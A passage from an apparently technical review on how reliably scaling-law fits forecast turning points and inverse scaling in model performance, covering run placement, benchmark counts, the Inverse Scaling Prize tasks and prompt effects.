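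SL² is not designed for a study with five models. Its first step alone takes 10 runs for the sum of a falling and a rising power law, and 15 for a one-break BNSL. It also chooses runs to distinguish between versions of the formula it is given, so if that formula can only fall, SL² does not choose runs to test for a rise.

*SLDBench v2* tested whether AI agents could choose both the formula and the runs. When eight agent systems received all the data, their median R² was between 0.72 and 0.75. When they had to select runs within a budget, the median fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. In one failure, an agent chose eight runs in each of four series but only two small ones in each of 14 others. It assumed that all the series shared an exponent, extrapolated some of them by a factor of up to 1,000 and scored −10.8. Meng and colleagues point out that a few larger runs in those 14 series could have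 tested the assumption.

### Five runs placed in two ways

The best sizes for estimating a power law can be poor for finding a turning point. Lourie and colleagues use the weights described above to decide how many tuning runs to give each size, though they have not yet tried the plan in practice. In their four-size example, the second-smallest size has a weight of zero and gets a single run. But a curve that falls and then rises may differ most from a straight line at the middle sizes.

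Suppose that a researcher wants to forecast the error of a model with a trillion parameters and can choose between two sets of five runs that cost about the same:

- Ends: two models with 0.1 billion parameters and three with 60 billion.
- Spread: one model each with 0.1, 0.6, 3, 18 and 100 billion parameters.

If the curve is a pure power law and all runs are equally noisy, placing the runs at the ends of the size range is better. The standard error of the forecast is 23 per cent smaller, a reduction that would otherwise take about two-thirds more runs.

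Now suppose the curve is the one from the seed example, with its lowest error at 6.2 billion parameters. Without noise, the ends placement gives errors of 0.65 and 0.43, and a straight line through them predicts 0.36 at a trillion parameters. If the runs scatter by 2 per cent, the 95 per cent prediction interval is about 0.33 to 0.39, but the true error is 0.83. The researcher would have no warning that the line was wrong, because a line can always pass through the averages at two sizes.

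The spread placement gives errors of 0.65, 0.44, 0.35, 0.36 and 0.47, which clearly fall and then rise. But even if the researcher knew the right formula and the noise level, the forecast interval at a trillion parameters would run from about 0.69 to 1.

If the curve doesn't turn, the spread placement makes the standard error 29 per cent larger. Being able to detect a reversal is worth that increase, so five different sizes are a better default unless there is strong evidence for a power law. They would still miss a turn above 100 billion parameters, or a brief reversal between two neighbouring sizes.

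The researcher could also train the models in stages, starting with the smallest, the largest and one halfway between them on a logarithmic axis. A straight line through the errors at 0.1 and 100 billion parameters predicts an error of about 0.55 at 3 billion, but the measured error is 0.35. An error floor could also put the middle point below the line, but it could not make the middle model better than the largest. The researcher can then train the last two models on either side of the middle size to locate the turn.

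### Sampling around a known minimum

Researchers already look for one kind of turning point when they decide how large a model to train with a fixed amount of compute. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large sees too little data. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the standard formula gives

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

At a fixed compute budget, loss is a floor plus one term that falls as model size grows and another that rises. A common way to find the size with the lowest loss is to train several sizes and fit a parabola to their losses against the logarithm of model size. Czech, Xu and colleagues tested this method in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), using noise-free simulated data with 15 model sizes at each of five compute budgets.

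When the model sizes ranged from half to twice the best size, extrapolating the minimum to a larger budget gave an error of 0.3 per cent in the best number of training tokens. When they ranged from one-sixteenth to 16 times the best size, the error was 5.1 per cent, because the true curve is not a parabola. But when the samples were centred on three times the best number of tokens, the narrowest range gave the largest error. Directly fitting the full formula recovered the right constants.

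A narrow range therefore works well only if the researcher already knows roughly where the minimum is. Czech and colleagues found signs of off-centre sampling in the published data for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek, even though their developers knew a minimum existed. A forecaster looking for an unexpected reversal has less information and should start with a wide range.

### Tests on curves that reverse

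None of these studies shows how well a method chooses model sizes for a task on which larger models do worse. Choshen et al. and Lourie et al. fitted loss with the standard formula, in which adding parameters always lowers loss if the amount of data stays fixed. The main results of *SLDBench v2* combine all 30 tasks, so they give no separate score for curves that reverse.

Li and colleagues left a U-shaped scaling task out of their tests because the available formulas fitted it poorly even with all the data. They warn that SL² may be less reliable when the early runs show no sign of an abrupt change and the formula cannot represent one. One of their eight tasks does have a turning point, because loss gets worse when the learning rate is too low or too high. With the largest budget, SL² scored 0.22 on this task, its lowest score on any of the eight. Researchers can vary the learning rate on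 a small model using little compute, but they can only measure a turn in model size by training larger models.

The closest test is Lee and colleagues' experiment on choosing the next point to measure, because their real curves include examples of double descent. However, the experiment didn't account for the compute needed to measure each point.

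## How often fits have been wrong about a bend

A researcher could measure how often forecasts get bends wrong by holding out the later points of many measured curves and forecasting them from the earlier ones. The collection would need to include curves that bend, with the held-out points starting before the bend, and curves that don't, with the held-out points starting at similar scales. The researcher would then count how often the forecasts missed a bend, predicted one that didn't occur, or put one at the wrong scale.

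Missed turns and false alarms need to be counted separately if turns are uncommon. Suppose 10 curves in 100 turn. A forecaster who never predicts a turn gets 90 curves right. Another who finds 6 of the 10 turns and raises 9 false alarms gets 87 right, but is the only one to warn of any turns.

No published study seems to have run this test on curves across model sizes. Few suitable curves exist, because each needs several sizes before the turn and at least one well beyond it, and most model families have no more than eight sizes. Estimating the share of missed turns to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 curves that turn.

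M1 to M4 produce curves that can't change direction, so they miss every upturn in error and never predict one that doesn't happen. BNSL can predict an upturn, but only an experiment can show how often it puts one in the right place.

Lee and colleagues came closest to such an experiment when they cut 16 double-descent curves at various points. As described earlier, their network missed a rise that began after the cutoff, and BNSL wrongly predicted that a rise already under way would continue. They report plots and average scores for each cutoff but don't count missed turns. Because all the curves they chose show double descent, their test also can't measure false alarms, and a method that predicted a recovery after every rise would do well on it.

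### Held-out scores for five formulas

Most comparisons of formulas report the error on held-out points but not whether the forecast had the right shape. Caballero and colleagues compared BNSL with the four older formulas on 72 image-classification curves and 20 language curves, all plotted against the amount of training data. The table shows how often each formula extrapolated best.

| Formula | Image classification | Language |
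|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2 of 72 | 2 of 20 |
| M2 | 3 of 72 | 1 of 20 |
| M3 | 7 of 72 | 2 of 20 |
| M4 | 10 of 72 | 0 of 20 |
| BNSL | 50 of 72 (69%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with more curves and reported the average RMSLE, where lower is better.

| Curves | Number | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | BNSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 72 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.062 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
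| Language tasks and small language models | 44 | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| Training runs of many language models | 192 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Double descent | 16 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.133 | 0.091 | 0.047 |

On image classification, BNSL won 50 of the 72 comparisons, but its average error in the second table is almost the same as M4's (0.0406 and 0.0415). One reason is that a count of wins doesn't measure their size. A formula that wins nine comparisons by 0.01 and loses the tenth by 0.09 has the same average error as its rival.

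BNSL's errors are very uneven. In Caballero and colleagues' results, five of the 72 curves account for about 41 per cent of its total error. All five come from one type of network, the MLP mixer, tested on Caltech101, a small set of photographs. BNSL's RMSLE on them ranges from 0.15 to 0.21, and even the pure power law did better on all five. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, BNSL's errors are mostly below 0.01, so its many wins there lower the average only slightly.

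The other reason is that the two teams fitted BNSL differently. BNSL clearly beats M4 in Caballero and colleagues' own 72 scores, with an average error of 0.032 against 0.042. Lee and colleagues got the same average for M4 but a worse one for BNSL. The BNSL code they received did not specify how to choose the number of breaks or when to discard early points, so they tried four procedures. Depending on the procedure, BNSL's average error ranged from 0.041 to 0.058 on image classification and from 0.038 to 0.099 on double descent. With the worst of the four, BNSL did slightly worse on double descent than M4, which cannot represent a rise.

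BNSL did worst relative to M4 on the 192 training runs, where its average error was more than twice M4's. Loss usually falls smoothly during training, so BNSL's extra constants may have fitted noise near the cut, which then distorted the forecast. If so, some of the forecasts contained false bends, but we can't tell how many from an average error.

These scores are also weak evidence about breaks beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues say the points they fitted include the region around a break unless they note otherwise, so most of their successes are forecasts of how a curve continues after a break already in the data. In the exceptions they studied closely, such as four-digit addition, the forecast failed unless the data reached the break.

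The scores are also weak evidence about model size, because at most 40 of Lee and colleagues' 324 curves have it on the horizontal axis.

### How often curves turn

Forecasts from a formula that cannot turn will have the wrong shape at least as often as the curves turn. The most careful count of curves that turn is in *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), which measured how the error of more than 20 standard learning algorithms changes with the number of training examples. Its main analysis covers 72 datasets, each a table of features such as measurements or survey answers. The study increased the number of examples by about 9 per cent at a time and repeated each measurement 25 times with different splits of the data.

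To decide whether a curve really rises, they found the pair of dataset sizes with the largest increase in error and tested whether chance could explain it. Searching many pairs is likely to turn up a large increase by chance, so they divided the significance level by the number of pairs. With 60 sizes, for example, there are 1,770 pairs, which lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.00003. This test can't be applied to a typical family of language models, because it has only one run per size.

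Error rose significantly somewhere on 11.1 per cent of the curves. On 4.4 per cent it rose to a peak and then fell, and on 7.1 per cent it was still significantly above an earlier value at the largest dataset size. Yan and colleagues warn that error on some of the curves in this second group might fall again with more data. An older version of the database, with a quarter as many sizes per curve, showed significant rises on only 5.1 per cent, barely above the test's allowed false-positive rate. Some of that difference may arise because the two versions cover different datasets, but coarse spacing can also hide a narrow peak. The sizes in model families are spaced much more coarsely.

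Yan and colleagues call a curve ill-behaved if it rises somewhere or if its improvement speeds up instead of slowing down. The share of ill-behaved curves varied so much between algorithms that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. It was 1.5 per cent for decision trees, 28 per cent for small neural networks and 58 per cent for one type of support vector machine, a method that separates classes with a boundary. For the neural networks, rescaling the input features to a common spread removed most of the problem.

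Some of these bends can be predicted without taking measurements or fitting a curve. For example, the error of linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, peaks when the number of training examples roughly equals the number of features. No comparable rule exists for the tasks on which larger language models do worse.

Yan and colleagues also fitted a power law with four constants to each curve. The typical squared error was more than ten times as high on curves that rise somewhere as on those that don't. They measured this error at the fitted points, so it shows that the formula has the wrong shape but not how badly it forecasts. Their database has thousands of complete curves, with and without turns, so the truncation test could be run on it. That would show how often fits miss a turn as training data grow, though the result might not apply to model size.

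For language models, the available counts are of inverse scaling, not turning points. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) cites a count in which 12 of the 204 tasks (about 6 per cent) in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, showed inverse scaling. Many of the 12 had design quirks that could explain the decline. The paper's own analysis found inverse scaling on 7.7 per cent of individual benchmark problems. It attributes this to larger models overthinking under the prompts used, and changing the prompts supported that explanation.

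*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared pairs of models within each of four families that answer questions about images. Overall accuracy mostly rose with size, but the paper counted 375 cases in which the larger model did worse on a benchmark subtask, such as counting objects. These cases made up between 3.3 and 3.9 per cent of the comparisons in three families and 9.0 per cent in the fourth, which had only one pair of models. The threshold for a case was a margin of five questions, which is 25 percentage points on a subtask with 20 questions but less than half a point on one with 1,109.

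The 375 cases came from 171 combinations of a family and a subtask. In 87 per cent of these combinations, accuracy rose between some sizes and fell between others, which the paper compares to the U-shaped curves that Wei and colleagues found. But noise alone would give a similar figure, so this is weak evidence that the curves have real turning points. If three models' scores came in random order, five of the six possible orders would include a decline, and four of those five, or 80 per cent, would also include a rise. With four models, the share would be 96 per cent.

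### Forty-six language tasks

Early attempts to forecast task scores used model size, data or compute directly, and the relationship was often noisy. Many researchers now use a model's loss on ordinary text instead. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how well this works on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. In the best case, the task score follows

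y = a e^(cx) + b

where x is the loss on a fixed set of text and a, b and c are constants. The score is then a straight-line function of e^(cx), which makes it easy to extrapolate.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, followed such a line closely. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five groups: inverse scaling, non-monotonic curves, noisy improvement, no clear trend, and sudden improvement that an S-curve describes better. Only the first two groups contain declines, so not all 28 tasks have a turning point. The sorting used the complete curves, so it measures how often a simple formula describes the data, not how often a forecast from small models fails.

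They then compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of Magnusson and colleagues, who had trained similar models and used ten of the same tasks. On three of the ten, the trend looked different:

- CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, gave a non-monotonic curve in the first study and a regular one in the second. The first study used fewer answer options, and the two also differed in model design and question format.
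- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study, whose models covered a narrow range of loss. A trend was visible over the first study's wider range.
- MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the curves had different shapes and different amounts of noise.

A fit that predicted steady improvement on CommonsenseQA would have been wrong in one laboratory and right in the other, so a forecaster can't treat the turning point as a property of the task.

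Errors in the test can also produce a reversal. Lourie and colleagues left out SIQA, a test of social reasoning, because the evaluation software had marked wrong answers as correct. McKenzie and colleagues point out that swapping the labels on simple true-or-false questions would almost certainly produce inverse scaling, since better models would more often give the answer that counts as wrong. They had people answer a sample of questions from each winning task in their own contest, and these people agreed with the official answers at least 98 per cent of the time.

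### Tasks chosen because they got worse

That contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, provides the best-known evidence about declines that later reverse. Entrants submitted 99 tasks on which they expected larger language models to do worse, along with plots of GPT-3's results. The organisers then tested the entries on other series of models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task could not win just because of a quirk of GPT-3. They awarded prizes to 11 tasks.

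Wei and colleagues tested the 11 tasks on PaLM models. The largest has 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, six became U-shaped and one improved throughout. Someone who extended the contest's downward trends to PaLM could therefore have been wrong about the direction on up to seven tasks.

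Seven in 11 can't be treated as a general error rate for forecasts, because the organisers chose tasks on which performance declined. The sample therefore contains almost no ordinary improving curves and can't show how often forecasters miss the start of a decline. A task would also have been less likely to win if performance had already recovered within the range of the contest's models. Even if the 11 tasks were a random sample of declining ones, the 95 per cent interval for the share that becomes U-shaped would run from 23 to 83 per cent.

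The result also depends on four models from one family. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, was trained on 40 billion tokens, about a twentieth of the number that the largest model's compute implies it was trained on. A model with so little training is more likely to guess. If guessing scores better than following the distractor, more training could have lowered the smallest model's accuracy and flattened the left side of some of the U-shaped curves. Wei and colleagues did not test this by training a second version of the small model.

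They described the shape across all four sizes without fitting any curves, so a task counts as U-shaped whether the turn came early or late. If accuracy was lowest at 8 billion parameters, it would already have begun to recover at 62 billion, and a forecaster with only the three smaller models would have had some warning.

Many of the recoveries were small. On the spelling-mistake task described earlier and on a logic task, the largest model still scored close to or below the smallest. A forecast of no change might have had a lower error than one that correctly predicted a recovery but overestimated its size.

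### How the prompt changes the curve

Wei and colleagues also ran the tasks with one solved example at the start of the prompt, and none of the four remaining cases of inverse scaling persisted. For most tasks, they then tried an example that included step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the tasks whose resulting curves they describe in detail.

| Task | What the model has to do | Original prompt | One example | One example with reasoning |
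|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that would help answer a question | Inverse | U-shaped | Improves |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Inverse | U-shaped | Improves |
| Redefine | Use a new definition of a familiar symbol | Inverse | Flat | Improves |
| Prompt Injection | Ignore instructions inside a text | Inverse | U-shaped | Not tested |
| Negation QA | Answer a question containing "not" | U-shaped | U-shaped | Improves |
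| Modus Tollens | Infer that a claim is false | U-shaped | U-shaped | Flat, near 100% |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation differently | U-shaped | U-shaped | Inverted U |

Giving the largest model one example did not make it good at these tasks. On six of the ten tasks with U-shaped or flat curves, it still did little or no better than the smallest model. Some of the changes in shape are also less encouraging than they look. For instance, performance on Redefine improves with model size in the last column partly because the smaller models did worse with reasoning than without it.

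The same four models therefore produced up to three different curve shapes on one task. A curve fitted to results from one prompt may predict performance accurately for that prompt but not for the ways people will use the model. Forecasters need a separate curve for each combination of task and prompt, and anyone reporting an error rate for forecasts would have to state which prompts it covers.

The shape of the curve can also depend on the range of models tested. The Prompt Injection task showed inverse scaling on PaLM but an inverted U over McKenzie and colleagues' wider range of models.

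### Results from newer models

There is little evidence from newer models. McKenzie and colleagues received GPT-4's results on five of the tasks and show an example in which it corrected a spelling mistake that it should have copied. Because they did not know how much compute GPT-4 had used, they could only mark its scores at the edge of their plots, and the scores cannot be used to locate a turning point.

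*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) ran nine of the prize tasks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, varying how long each model reasoned rather than model size. Accuracy mostly rose or stayed flat with longer reasoning. All three models improved on the spelling-mistake task, while their accuracy on Negation QA and Into the Unknown hardly changed.

These results don't show whether the old declines have disappeared. A large model might do worse than a smaller one from the same family at every length of reasoning, even if both improve with longer reasoning. Testing this would require running several sizes of a current model family on the prize tasks, with the same prompts and amount of reasoning. There seems to be no such published test.

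### A reversal that depends on the score

Whether a decline appears at all can depend on the score used. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked language models to forecast quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse, such as the number of cases in an epidemic. They used the Brier score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The Brier score applies to a yes-or-no question and is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The CRPS applies to a forecast of the quantity itself and adds up the same squared gap over every possible threshold.

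Scores on yes-or-no questions and scores on numerical forecasts can rank two models differently. Suppose, as an invented example, that an epidemic ends with 1,000 cases a day. A weaker model gave an 80 per cent chance of more than 500, and a stronger one gave 95 per cent. Their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.0025, where lower is better, so the stronger model wins easily. Each model also forecast a number that cases had a 90 per cent chance of staying below. The weaker model's number was 5,000 and the stronger model's was 1 million. The standard penalty for this kind of overestimate is a tenth of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 400 for the weaker model and 99,900 for the stronger one.

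Merrill and colleagues found this pattern in forecasts about a simulated strategy game, where models predicted quantities such as the size of a civilisation's treasury. They ranked 28 models by standard benchmark results and calculated the rank correlation with forecasting performance, which is positive when more capable models forecast better. The correlation based on CRPS was 0.67 for the nearest dates and −0.42 for the most distant. For the most distant dates, the correlation based on the Brier score was 0.45. It was also positive when they calculated Brier scores from the same numerical forecasts, so the question format did not cause the difference.

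The forecasts were weak at their upper end. More capable models detected the accelerating growth and extended it further, so they were further off when it stopped. A curve fitted before a turning point is wrong in much the same way. In simulated epidemics the correlation was −0.62, but it was 0.61 when Merrill and colleagues replaced the accelerating growth with straight-line growth and kept the collapse.

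The pattern also appeared in real data. For 1,339 measles seasons in American states before the vaccine, the correlation was 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead. It did not reverse for influenza, which usually grows less explosively. Prompts also mattered here. Telling the models that a series showed Covid-19 cases, and naming the country and start date, changed the correlation from −0.49 to 0.39. Similar information about periods of hyperinflation made no difference, even though the models could identify nearly all the episodes when asked.

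These correlations are not scaling curves, because the models came from many developers and differed in training as well as size, and a single correlation can't show where a curve turns. Merrill and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with Meta's Llama-3.1 at 70 and 405 billion parameters, each with and without the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. On simulated epidemics, both the larger size and the further training made long-range forecasts worse by CRPS. The further training increased the error at least tenfold on 41 per cent of the epidemics at the smaller size and on 63 per cent at the larger one. Two sizes are too few to tell whether forecasts from a still larger Llama model would keep getting worse or start to improve.
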